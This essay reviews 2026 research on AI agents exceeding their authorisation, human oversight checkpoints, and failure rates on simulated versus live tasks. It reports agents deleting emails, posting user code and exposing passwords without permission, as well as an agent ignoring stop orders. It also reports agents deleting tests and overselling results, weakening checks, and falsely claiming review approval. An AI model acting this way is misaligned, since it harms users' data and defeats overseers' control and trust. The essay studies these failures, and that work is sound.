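The easiest way to limit an agent is to tell it what it may do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how well agents stay within such limits when nothing enforces them. In one example, a user asks for suggestions about which emails to archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some itself. In another, the agent is allowed to consult a forum about a programming error, but it posts the user's code there.

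One study built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases and ran each with four models, two levels of reasoning and three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. For every task, it listed actions that the simulated environment would allow but the user had not authorised. Agents took at least one of these actions in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, reasoning level and harness to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1% at high effort and 19.3% at low effort).

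The agents exceeded their authority only slightly less often when doing so would cause direct harm (17.9% of runs) than when it would not (20.8%). They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Because the tasks come from cases in which an agent had already overstepped, the rates in everyday use are probably lower.

Zhang, Li and colleagues did not test enforcement. Blocking every action on their lists would have brought the rate to zero by definition, but they wrote those lists knowing how an agent had misbehaved in a similar case. A programmer can derive rules in advance from an airline's policy, but a person who asks for help with an inbox does not supply a list of forbidden actions. Broad restrictions are often easier to set. For example, read-only access to the mailbox would have prevented the deletions without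 anyone having to predict them.

Clear written limits can still have a large effect. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests and recorded whether they did more than the user had asked, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but it did so in 17.1% of cases when only that statement was removed. The increase was between 11.9 and 17.2 percentage points for every model they compared in this way. Qu and colleagues see this mainly as a flaw in benchmarks, since a test that states the limits doesn't measure whether an agent can infer them. The result also gives users a good reason to state limits in their prompts.

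The type of harness also seems to matter. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that summarises the same experiments, reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI overstepped substantially more often than OpenHands, which asks before it continues. These products differ in other ways too, so asking first may not fully explain the difference. In *SNARE* (2026), which generates scenarios designed to provoke overstepping, agents did so in 19.51% of harmless tasks. In one example, all four agents exposed production passwords while moving a database.

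A written limit can cover situations that nobody has foreseen, but the agent may ignore it. A gate stops only the actions its author thought of, but it stops them regardless of how the agent has interpreted the request.

### False alarms, delay and blocked agents

False alarms are likely to be more of a nuisance in practice than in Althoubi's test, where four out of five commands were invalid. If only 50 of an agent's 1,000 commands were invalid, the full check would catch 48 of them but also flag 95 of the 950 valid ones, so about two out of three flags would be wrong. Althoubi recommends blocking a command only if it fails the check for grammar or for missing programs, and giving a warning if it fails the check of options.

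A harness that enforced milestones would cause a similar problem. In the runs that Wang, Gooding and colleagues used to validate their subgoals, about 40% of successful runs skipped at least one subgoal because the agent found another way to finish. A control checkpoint that required every subgoal would have held up those runs, so the subgoals were much better as a rough measure of progress than as conditions for continuing.

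Delay depends mainly on whether the check uses a language model. Althoubi's command check took a median of 2.55 milliseconds once it had read a program's help text, and the airline gates only looked up a few records. The web agent with subgoals needed more than 19 seconds per step when it had a large, fixed allowance for reasoning. Letting the agent decide how much to reason reduced the delay and kept the success rate almost the same. Scout's method also adds work because the agent has to attempt each task several times.

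The biggest drawback may be that a blocked agent often fails anyway. On the airline tasks where gates intervened, GPT-4o-mini still failed two-thirds of its runs. In one task, the same gate blocked it repeatedly, and it failed all five runs without finding a permitted alternative. GPT-5.2 did better, but its success rate fell on three of the tasks where gates intervened, which suggests that rules chosen for one model can hinder another.

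When a check blocks an agent's action, the task may still fail, but that can be better than a failure that goes unnoticed. The forbidden cancellation has not gone through, and the record shows which rule stopped it. Similarly, Afoud and Wu's agent stopped working on the question it could not answer and recorded why, whereas the version without checks ran until something cut it off.

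## Tests of human checkpoints

A gate can stop an agent from cancelling the wrong ticket, but a person can also finish the customer's request and judge matters that no rule covers. People can take part in a run in three main ways. In a takeover, a person watches the agent and steps in when it goes wrong. In a request for help, the agent asks a person for information or assistance. An approval point stops the run at a fixed place, such as before a payment, until a person agrees.

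Researchers have measured how takeovers and requests for help affect success rates. Approval points are common in commercial agents, but the experiments below don't compare the same agent with and without them. The evidence on approval points is indirect, mostly from studies of whether people notice an agent's errors.

### Taking over from the agent

*ProSoftArena* (2026) is a benchmark of 436 tasks in 13 professional programs, such as Photoshop and AutoCAD. One of its experiments added a human expert to tasks in the code editor VSCode. In the takeover condition, the expert watched the agent live, took control after a serious error or before an irreversible action, fixed the problem and handed control back. In another condition, the agent could use a command to request help, and the expert did only what the agent asked.

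The basic tasks use one function of a program, and the mid-level tasks combine several functions into a complete piece of work. The last two columns describe the takeover condition.

| Model and task level | Success alone | Success with takeover | Success when able to ask | Takeovers per task | Expert's working time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic | 55.6% | 100% | 55.6% | 1.0 | 16.0 s |
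| GPT-5, mid-level | 26.7% | 73.3% | 33.3% | 2.9 | 47.5 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, basic | 38.9% | 100% | 38.9% | 1.4 | 20.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, mid-level | 6.7% | 66.7% | 13.3% | 3.9 | 62.4 s |

Takeover raised Qwen's success rate on mid-level tasks tenfold and cut the average run from 44.6 steps to 12.5. But the percentages match a sample of only 15 mid-level tasks, so Qwen probably went from one success to ten.

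Much of this gain probably came from the expert doing the work. Across all 13 programs, a person working alone needs an average of 14.8 seconds for a basic task and 83.1 seconds for a mid-level one. The VSCode tasks may be quicker or slower than average, but on basic tasks the expert spent slightly longer helping than a person typically needs for the whole task. On mid-level tasks with Qwen, the expert spent 62.4 seconds helping, three-quarters of the typical time, excluding the time spent watching.

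The expert and Qwen together also failed a third of the mid-level tasks, even though an expert had completed every task when the benchmark's makers checked the grading. Many runs succeeded only because the expert took over, but it's doubtful that this saved time. A fair test would compare the pair with an expert working alone.

The option to ask for help made little difference because the agents hardly used it. On mid-level tasks, GPT-5 asked an average of 0.3 times per task and Qwen 0.2 times, and each probably gained one extra success. Neither model asked for help on basic tasks, although GPT-5 failed 44% of them and Qwen 61%.

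### Agents that guess instead of asking

Agents may seldom have asked in VSCode because they didn't realise that they were failing. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI tested whether agents ask when they lack information that they can't find or guess. They adapted 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks so that each contains three to five "blockers", which are pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. For example, one database task is to count the "quick pit stops" in motor races, but it doesn't specify how quick a stop has to be.

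Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the baseline, it had neither the missing information nor anyone to ask. With full information, it received all the answers at the start. In the third condition, it could use a tool to ask a simulated person questions. Another language model played this person and compared each question with a list of the blockers. It returned the answer if the question addressed one of them, and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

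Trinh and colleagues score the questions by recall, the share of blockers that the agent resolved by asking, and precision, the share of its questions that addressed a blocker. Their combined score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 penalises an agent that asks about everything. An agent that resolves four of five blockers but asks 50 questions to do so has a precision of 8% and an Ask-F1 of only 14.5%.

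In the table, success means that at least one of three attempts passed.

| Model and type of task | Success with full information | Success when able to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
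| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models could almost never pass without asking, but that strong models could usually pass with full information. The baseline scores were therefore close to zero by design. The new finding is that, when the models could ask, they closed little of the gap between their scores without asking and their scores with full information.

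The all-or-nothing grading makes the models look worse at asking than they are. An agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. If Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 61.2% chance of resolving each one, it would resolve all four blockers in a typical database task about 14% of the time, and do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time:

0.612⁴ ≈ 14%

1 − (1 − 0.14)³ ≈ 36%

That is close to its actual success rate of 39.3%. So an agent that asks about most of what it needs to know can still fail most of these tasks.

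The models also failed in different ways. The two GPT models seldom detected missing information and carried on with wrong assumptions. Gemini found more of the gaps in database tasks, but many of its questions were too broad. Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. A reminder to ask when unsure might help Claude, but it would do little for a model that is confident in its wrong assumptions.

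Asking every question at the start does not solve the problem either. When Claude had the written task but could not explore the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%, because most gaps appear only during the work. A person who approves an agent's plan before work begins will probably miss many of the same gaps.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a blocker, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward based on the share of blockers it had found. Both its questions and its success rate improved on 30 database tasks and 30 programming tasks that it had not seen in training. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that asking for help is partly a general skill.

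These tasks exaggerate the value of asking, because their makers removed any that a lucky guess could solve, and because the simulated person always knows the answer and never minds being interrupted. In an office, a sensible guess is often right and a question takes up a colleague's time. The results show that agents are poor at recognising what they can't work out, but not how often this matters in ordinary tasks.

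Agents show the same weakness in desktop work. In *DeskCraft*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 538 tasks in programs such as video editors and 3D design tools. In 152 of the tasks, a simulated user answers questions, interrupts with new instructions or gives feedback when the agent says it has finished. GPT-5.4 completed 27.6% of these interactive tasks and Kimi-K2.6 25.7%. Both did worst on tasks that required them to ask for clarification, usually because they committed to their first guess.

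Agents did best when the user gave specific corrections, and less well when the user interrupted and changed the plan. Agents may therefore handle a review of finished work better than an interruption halfway through. But Wang, Xiong and colleagues used different tasks for each kind of interaction, which may explain some of the difference.

These experiments used models from early 2026 or before. Newer models may ask more readily, but in June 2026 the agents in OSWorld 2.0 were still guessing instead of asking.

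### Calling for help after repeated failures

The harness can also trigger the call for help, so that the agent doesn't have to recognise its own uncertainty. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) tests this in the video game Minecraft. The agent splits a task into subtasks, each with a step limit, and running out of steps counts as a failure. The agent first tries to correct itself, and the harness calls a human expert once consecutive failures exceed a set number.

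Ten experienced players each served as the expert for all 15 tasks. On hard tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, the agent alone succeeded 10% of the time. When the expert read a log of the agent's actions and gave advice, the success rate rose to 68%. It reached 82% when a trained language model questioned the expert and turned the answers into a plan. This model also cut the expert's time per hard task from 310 seconds to 79, about 6% of the total.

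Unlike the expert in VSCode, these players only gave advice and did none of the agent's work. They supplied information the agent lacked, for instance that mining stone requires a pickaxe and that the best way to find stone is to dig down. A newer model might already have this information and gain much less from the advice. The software also had ready-made responses to some advice, such as walking forward for ten seconds when the agent was told to leave a desert.

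Wang, He and Lu then varied the threshold on two tasks. When making a wooden sword, a fairly easy task, the agent still succeeded every time with a threshold of five failures. When making a stone pickaxe, its success rate fell sharply when the threshold was above three. Raising the threshold from one to three cut the expert's share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%. They chose three for the main experiment, but two tasks from one game are too little evidence for recommending that number elsewhere.

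The experiment suggests that a simple counter can make up for an agent's tendency not to ask. It works in Minecraft because failures there are obvious. An agent that can't find stone eventually runs out of steps. This kind of checkpoint does nothing about silent failures, since an agent that copies the wrong figure into a spreadsheet and moves on would never trigger the counter.

### Do people notice an agent's errors?

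Takeovers and approval points both depend on a person recognising that something is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft web agent that lets users edit the plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with such agents.

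In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 31 attempts that finished without technical problems, 16 had the wrong result, even with a person supervising. On the aquarium task, 10 of 12 were wrong. The most common error was that the agent estimated the child's ticket price when it couldn't find it. This happened to six participants. Three of them noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer.

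The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed. An approval point before the purchase might not have revealed either error, because both came from earlier assumptions and the purchase itself could look normal.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

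Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface around the checklist and compared it with the original one. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They judged 72.9% of the answers correctly with the original interface and 77.1% with the new one. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the small improvement came entirely from their judgments of correct answers. They rejected two correct answers with the original interface and none with the new one.

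The new interface helped people find errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But it also made them more confident when they accepted wrong answers. Their confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, higher than the 4.2 they reported when they correctly spotted an error. The checklist may have contributed to this, because it showed a green tick wherever the agent claimed to have met a requirement, whether or not it had.

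These were favourable conditions for finding errors. Participants knew their job was to judge the answers, could search the web themselves, and had about five minutes for each. They still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. People probably check less carefully in everyday use, and one participant admitted being able to "shut [their] brain off when using these systems".

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

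*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results for supervision. Dark patterns are designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. The team built 16 websites, each with a different pattern. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight. They supervised by watching recordings of the agent, which they could pause to review an action, let continue to show approval, or skip the rest of if they disagreed.

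Participants avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising, averaged over the 16 patterns. The text reports that supervision improved avoidance on 14 patterns, but the published results show improvement on only 10. Four patterns stayed at 100%, and two got worse.

Part of the benefit came from the agent. In an earlier test without supervision, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulative patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Participants who supervised it avoided those 11 patterns 98% of the time on average, but they avoided the five that Operator had asked about only 54% of the time. Supervision may still have helped with those five, since participants had avoided them only 33% of the time when working alone.

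Supervisors also avoided some traps by abandoning the task whenever the agent did something unexpected. This counts as a success if the aim is to avoid manipulation, but it leaves the task undone. Supervisors also noticed manipulation slightly less often, reporting none in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen.

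Participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. This is some support for approval points, but each person supervised only eight recorded tasks, so the study can't show whether they would still look carefully at the hundredth request. Besides answering yes or no, some of Magentic-UI's users wanted to be able to suggest an alternative, or to return to the step with the error and continue from there.

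### The dispute over the human in the loop

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the usual forms of human oversight undermine themselves. Users have to pursue a goal while supervising an agent that produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them. After many routine requests, they stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. They also tend to accept a suggestion more easily when they see it before forming their own view.

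Over the longer term, human reviewers may lose skill. In 1983, Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice as a system takes over more of their work, and so are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also warn that careless approvals could reinforce bad behaviour, because developers train models on human feedback.

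The user studies directly support the claim that people miss errors. The evidence that people lose skills is weaker, since much of it comes from other kinds of automation and from people using AI for writing or analysis. Nobody in the experiments above supervised an agent for long enough to lose a skill. Mitchell and colleagues still want to keep people in the loop, and they recommend pauses at well-chosen points, rotating supervisors, and practice that maintains professional skills.

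In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) reach similar conclusions from fieldwork in a biology laboratory, but Passi co-wrote both works, so they are not independent. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand what the system can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it, so a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. In one example, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

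Checking only an agent's result may not reveal a flawed method. In one case from the laboratory, an agent had to calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. It used a single fly to represent the group, and because that fly happened to be typical, the answer fell within the permitted range. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The laboratory discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had produced the result.

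Passi and Singh suggest showing people a few telling signs instead of everything the agent does. The same researcher checked another analysis with a plot of a fly's left and right legs. The two lines should alternate when the fly walks, so a person can see at a glance if the agent has analysed the wrong data. But the plot still looks plausible if the agent shifts every label by one video frame.

Partnership on AI's 2025 report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes that software do most of the monitoring. Its contributors came from universities, civil society and companies including OpenAI and Microsoft. Under the proposal, an automated monitor would follow the run, flag anything unusual, and either stop the agent or call a person. How much monitoring an agent needs depends on how much harm an action could do, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much freedom the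 agent has. An agent that transfers money needs much closer monitoring than one that drafts a biography.

Srikumar, the report's lead author, adds in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that monitoring is for failures that nobody has predicted, which gates can't stop. But Partnership on AI acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly adjusted monitor may miss serious failures or overwhelm people with warnings. A later Partnership on AI report found that the software used to build agents doesn't consistently keep the records that monitoring requires.

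Both sides agree that a person can't follow every step and that human attention should be saved for important moments. They differ mainly on whether to start by improving the conditions in which people make judgements or by automating the search for problems.

Automated detection would relieve people only if its warnings were reliable, and the model verifiers in the previous section either flagged many sound runs or missed most of the flawed ones. A person would also still have to recognise the problem after a warning. Suppose that a monitor flagged 82% of faulty runs, as GPT-5.5 did with finished software runs, and that people recognised 54% of the flagged faults, as they did with Magentic-UI's wrong answers. Together they would catch about 44%:

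0.82 × 0.54 ≈ 44%

A warning that identified the suspicious step might help people do better than this. But every false alarm would add another routine request, and too many would bring back the approval fatigue that monitoring was supposed to prevent.

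## Whether simulated failure rates hold in real use

Simulated tests can overstate or understate how often agents fail in real work. Some failures counted against the agent are caused by faulty software, wrong answer keys or badly simulated people, which inflates the failure rate. Simulations also leave out some difficulties of real work, such as websites that block automated visitors, which lowers it.

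### Failures that are not the agent's

Wang and colleagues repeatedly found the same crash in failed runs from the Who&When collection. The directing agent in Magentic-One tried to update its progress log, the model provider's content filter rejected the request, and the run crashed. The experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

A text search of all 184 runs found this crash in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs (45%) and in none of the other 126, which used a different system. In 25 of the 26, the final answer came from the harness. Annotators had blamed the directing agent for 4 of these 25 failures and another agent, usually the one browsing the web, for the other 21. A diagnostic tool could therefore score well on these runs by blaming the browsing agent for an answer that the harness produced.

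The agents might have failed anyway. In the runs that Claude read in full, the main fault it recorded was never the crash itself, because the agents had already gone wrong earlier. Who&When also contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often such crashes happen overall. But their effect on a benchmark is easy to calculate. If an agent would succeed on 60% of tasks and a tenth of its runs crash at random, its measured success rate is

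0.6 × 0.9 = 54%

The same filter might also stop a real user's task. A more careful agent, or a reviewer checking its work, would not have prevented these failures.

Wrong answer keys are a different problem because they turn good work into failures. Reddy and colleagues ran their gate experiment on a corrected set of airline tasks, since labelling errors in the earlier release had put a ceiling on scores. If a share *e* of tasks have an answer key that no correct run can satisfy, and the agent truly fails a share *f* of the rest, then

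measured failure rate = e + (1 − e) × f

If 10% of tasks are mislabelled so that agents always fail them, an agent that truly fails half the time has a measured failure rate of 55%. An agent that truly fails 5% of the time has a measured rate of 14.5%, nearly three times its real rate. Label errors therefore distort measured failure rates most for the best agents. They can also hide failures, for instance if the answer key includes a refund that the policy forbids and the agent issues it.

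Simulated people can also raise or lower the measured failure rate. A simulated customer can make a careful agent fail by giving the wrong date, or let a careless one pass by volunteering too much information. Xu and colleagues found an ambiguous role description in TheAgentCompany, which shows that such errors happen, but one corrected case is little evidence of how common they are.

Mistakes by a simulated customer distort comparisons less than they distort the rates themselves. In the airline experiment, GPT-4.1 played the customer both with and without the gates, so its mistakes should have affected both conditions about equally. The improvement of 12.4 percentage points is therefore more likely to hold with real customers than either success rate is.

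### Everyday tasks on live websites

In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks across 144 real websites. The tasks include ordering a meal from DoorDash, applying to rent a flat through Zillow and setting up a meeting poll on Doodle.

A person first completed each task and identified the web request that would make it final. When an agent attempted the task, a browser extension captured and blocked that request to avoid placing a real order, but let all other traffic through. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the agent's run with the person's and decided whether the agent passed.

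Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had the best score, 33.3%. Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1% of the tasks, GLM-5 24.2% and GPT-5.4 only 6.5%. There were 68 tasks that none of the eight models completed. These results are from April 2026, and Steel.dev's leaderboard still consisted mostly of the same models in June, so the results don't show how the agents of late 2026 would do.

Zhang and colleagues contrast these scores with the much higher ones that the same models get on simulated benchmarks, which are 65% to 75% according to Neurohive's *ClawBench*. They conclude that strong performance on those benchmarks does not transfer to live websites. But the older benchmarks set different tasks, many of them shorter or limited to finding information. A fair comparison would give the same agent the same tasks on a live site and on a copy of it, and ClawBench does not include copies of its sites. Some simulated tests,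 such as AutomationBench, also had lower scores than ClawBench at the time.

The reasons for failure are better evidence of what simulations leave out. Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed runs closely and gave some of them more than one label:

| What went wrong | Runs |
|---|---|
| A defence against bots blocked the agent | 8 |
| The run stopped before the final submission | 7 |
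| The agent got stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| It chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| It repeated actions on a changing page until time ran out | 3 |
| It made up information for a form | 2 |

Suppose that these runs are typical, and that the agent would have completed every task where a bot defence stopped it. Its success rate would then have been

33.3% + 8/26 × 66.7% ≈ 54%

That is a generous estimate from a small sample, and it is still below 65%. So bot defences probably explain much of the gap, but not all. Other features of live sites or harder tasks could explain the rest.

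Bot defences are a real obstacle to using an agent to book a flight, but the failures they cause don't measure how well the agent works. In the Zillow task, GLM-5 reached a page that required it to press and hold a button to prove it was human. It identified the problem, tried several ways around it, and then went to another rental site, where it submitted nothing. Zillow might have blocked a more capable model too.

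The stops before submission are also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues describe a "last-mile hesitation" in which agents do most of the work but never press the final button. Stopping before spending someone's money may be sensible, and a real user could then approve the purchase. ClawBench has no user for the agent to ask, so stopping usually counts as failure. But not every such run involved hesitation. In Zhang and colleagues' main example, a skincare order, the record ends while the agent is typing the street address.

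### How reliable the live scores are

GPT-5.4's score of 6.5% is a particularly poor measure of its ability to use websites. Its median number of web requests per run was zero, so it never loaded a page in at least half of its runs. Zhang and colleagues mention refusals and early exits as causes of failure, and these must account for a large part of this model's result.

The judge's verdicts on GPT-5.4 are doubtful too. When a person reviewed the same 153 runs, the judge passed 10, the person passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, so they had no passes in common. They agreed on the other 85% of runs, but all of those were failures, and two people who picked equally few successes at random would agree about as often. The verdicts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 are much more convincing, because the judge passed 51 runs, the person passed 53, and 47 of these were the same.

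The live scores may also overstate how often agents complete tasks. Across all eight models, about 215 runs passed, but only 111 runs triggered the block on the final request, and some of those failed. So at least 104 of the passing runs, nearly half, never reached the request that would have completed the task. The rules count such a run as a pass if something stops the agent at a permitted point after it has done everything else. That may be a fair way to grade the agent, but the user's order would not have been placed.

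A newer version of the test reports the two stages separately. On TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard, the one listed model reached the right final request in 63 of 130 tasks, but the request's content was correct in only 24. Without the block, the other 39 requests would have gone to real companies with errors such as a bad address or the wrong item. Those failures would be worse than getting stuck at a login page, and a user might not notice them until the delivery arrived.

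### Tasks taken from real requests

Simulated tests can also mislead because they contain the wrong tasks. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RealClawBench*, compared several benchmarks with 76,155 sessions in which employees of one organisation used the OpenClaw agent. They sorted the real requests and the benchmark tasks into the same categories and measured the difference between the two mixes. One of their measures is total variation:

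TV = ½ × Σ |pᶜ − qᶜ|

Here *pᶜ* is the share of real requests in category *c*, and *qᶜ* is the share of benchmark tasks in that category. A value of 0 means the mixes are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. Lv and colleagues also used fixed text patterns to check what the instructions mention.

| Benchmark | Total variation | Names an existing folder or project | Asks the agent to run something |
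|---|---|---|---|
| RealClawBench | 0.27 | 38.4% | 75.4% |
| SWE-bench | 0.80 | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.97 | 3.4% | 58.4% |
| WebArena | 1.00 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

By this measure, Terminal-Bench has almost nothing in common with what these employees wanted. About 31% of the tasks in RealClawBench ask questions about data or code, 22% fix code and 20% create files. WebArena's distance is 1.00 because its web tasks fall outside the categories for OpenClaw requests. Those tasks can still be realistic, since people do shop online, and a different group of users would give different distances.

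Lv and colleagues built the 281 tasks in RealClawBench from a sample of the real sessions. They recreated the files the agent would have had, rewrote each request to make sense on its own, and wrote a program to check the result. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 65.8% of its runs and GPT-5.5 passed 65.0%. Each model solved 75.1% of the tasks at least once in three attempts.

Both models did far worse on harder simulated tests: Claude Opus 4.7 scored 9.9% on AutomationBench, and GPT-5.5 scored 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam. If the RealClawBench tasks are roughly typical, agents fail at users' everyday tasks far less often than difficult benchmarks suggest.

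The tasks may not be typical, though, because the way they were built probably made them easier. Rewriting removed much of the vagueness of real requests, and agents are bad at noticing when they lack information. The table's figures for folders and commands also describe the rewritten instructions, not what employees typed. Filtering removed failed or unclear sessions that left no result a program could check, and tasks that depended on private services were more likely to drop out. A third of runs failed on the rewritten requests, so the failure rate on the originals could be higher.

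Some of the remaining failures were minor. One task was to stop a program from leaking access tokens through an error message, and 26 of 44 recorded attempts failed. Several of these failures were serious because the agent destroyed other parts of the login code. Other attempts fixed the leak but failed because the agent left out a confirmation phrase that the checking program required.

### What coding agents do in real sessions

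Records of actual use avoid the problem of choosing realistic tasks, but they usually come without correct answers to check the agent's work against. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, used a model judge with a detailed rubric to look for two kinds of bad behaviour in about 8,600 real coding sessions. The first was overselling, which means making the work sound more complete or certain than it is. The second was monitor evasion, which means weakening a check or review without the user's permission.

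In one session, an agent converting a set of tests deleted one that it could not get to work, then reported that it had converted the integration tests. In other sessions, agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

The judge counted a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences. The headline rate of about 2% for each behaviour applies only to SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions:

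| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Across both sources, the rate is about 1.1% for each behaviour. The difference between the sources could come from the users, the projects or the models, and Zhang warns against using the data to compare models.

These figures measure how often agents oversell their work, which is different from how often they fail. An agent can give up and say so, or it can finish nearly everything but hide that it deleted a test. The rubric was also designed to avoid false alarms about severe cases, so it probably misses some. A person also took part in these sessions and could correct the agent along the way, which simulated tests rarely allow.

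The 2% does not contradict the results from AutomationBench, where Claude Opus 4.7 reported success in 72% of its failed runs. The 72% covers only failed runs, on tasks chosen to be difficult, and includes every false report, however small. The Transluce study does show that agents also misreport their work when nobody has designed a test to provoke it.

A model that judges whether agents succeeded in real sessions needs more than the agent's closing message. When Lv and colleagues gave a model only the final output of runs on their benchmark, it agreed with human verdicts 31.7% of the time. With the record of tool use and the results of checks, it agreed 81.5% of the time. Companies that want to know how often their agents fail will have to keep those records.

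### Research tasks at OpenAI

The best-known estimate of success in real work comes from OpenAI, which makes agents. *Research acceleration* (2026) covers research tasks that OpenAI's researchers had handed to its agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimates that the agents completed 46% of these tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March.

Some of the other 54% of tasks may have succeeded after a person stepped in, so they can't all be counted as failures. Fortune (2026) cited an earlier OpenAI account, from September, in which more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. A researcher can answer an agent's question and let it continue, but a benchmark would normally count the unfinished run as a failure.

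The tasks also change from month to month. Researchers decide what to delegate, and they presumably give agents more difficult work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. They may also learn which jobs to keep for themselves, which would exaggerate it. The mix matters because success varies so much. As Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. If researchers delegated equal numbers of these two kinds of task, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they shifted to 70% training-run checks, it would rise to about 63% with no change in the agents:

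0.7 × 79% + 0.3 × 25% ≈ 63%

Even so, 46% is strikingly low beside METR's 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours for public models. Under the half-life model, an agent with that horizon would succeed on about 93% of three-hour tasks:

2^(−3/27) ≈ 93%

Part of this gap comes from how people estimate time. An OpenAI researcher who knows the company's code may need three hours for a job that would take a skilled outsider much longer, and METR's times come from people without that knowledge. METR's 27-hour figure also applies to tasks with checkable answers, while research often involves unclear goals and large, unfamiliar systems. With differences this large, the gap can't be used to measure how much simulated tests overstate agents' abilities.

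### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta. Yue had told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent had done well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but it began deleting emails after Yue connected it to a larger, real one.

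Yue saw what was happening and sent messages ordering the agent to stop, according to screenshots described by Krebs on Security (2026). The agent carried on. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

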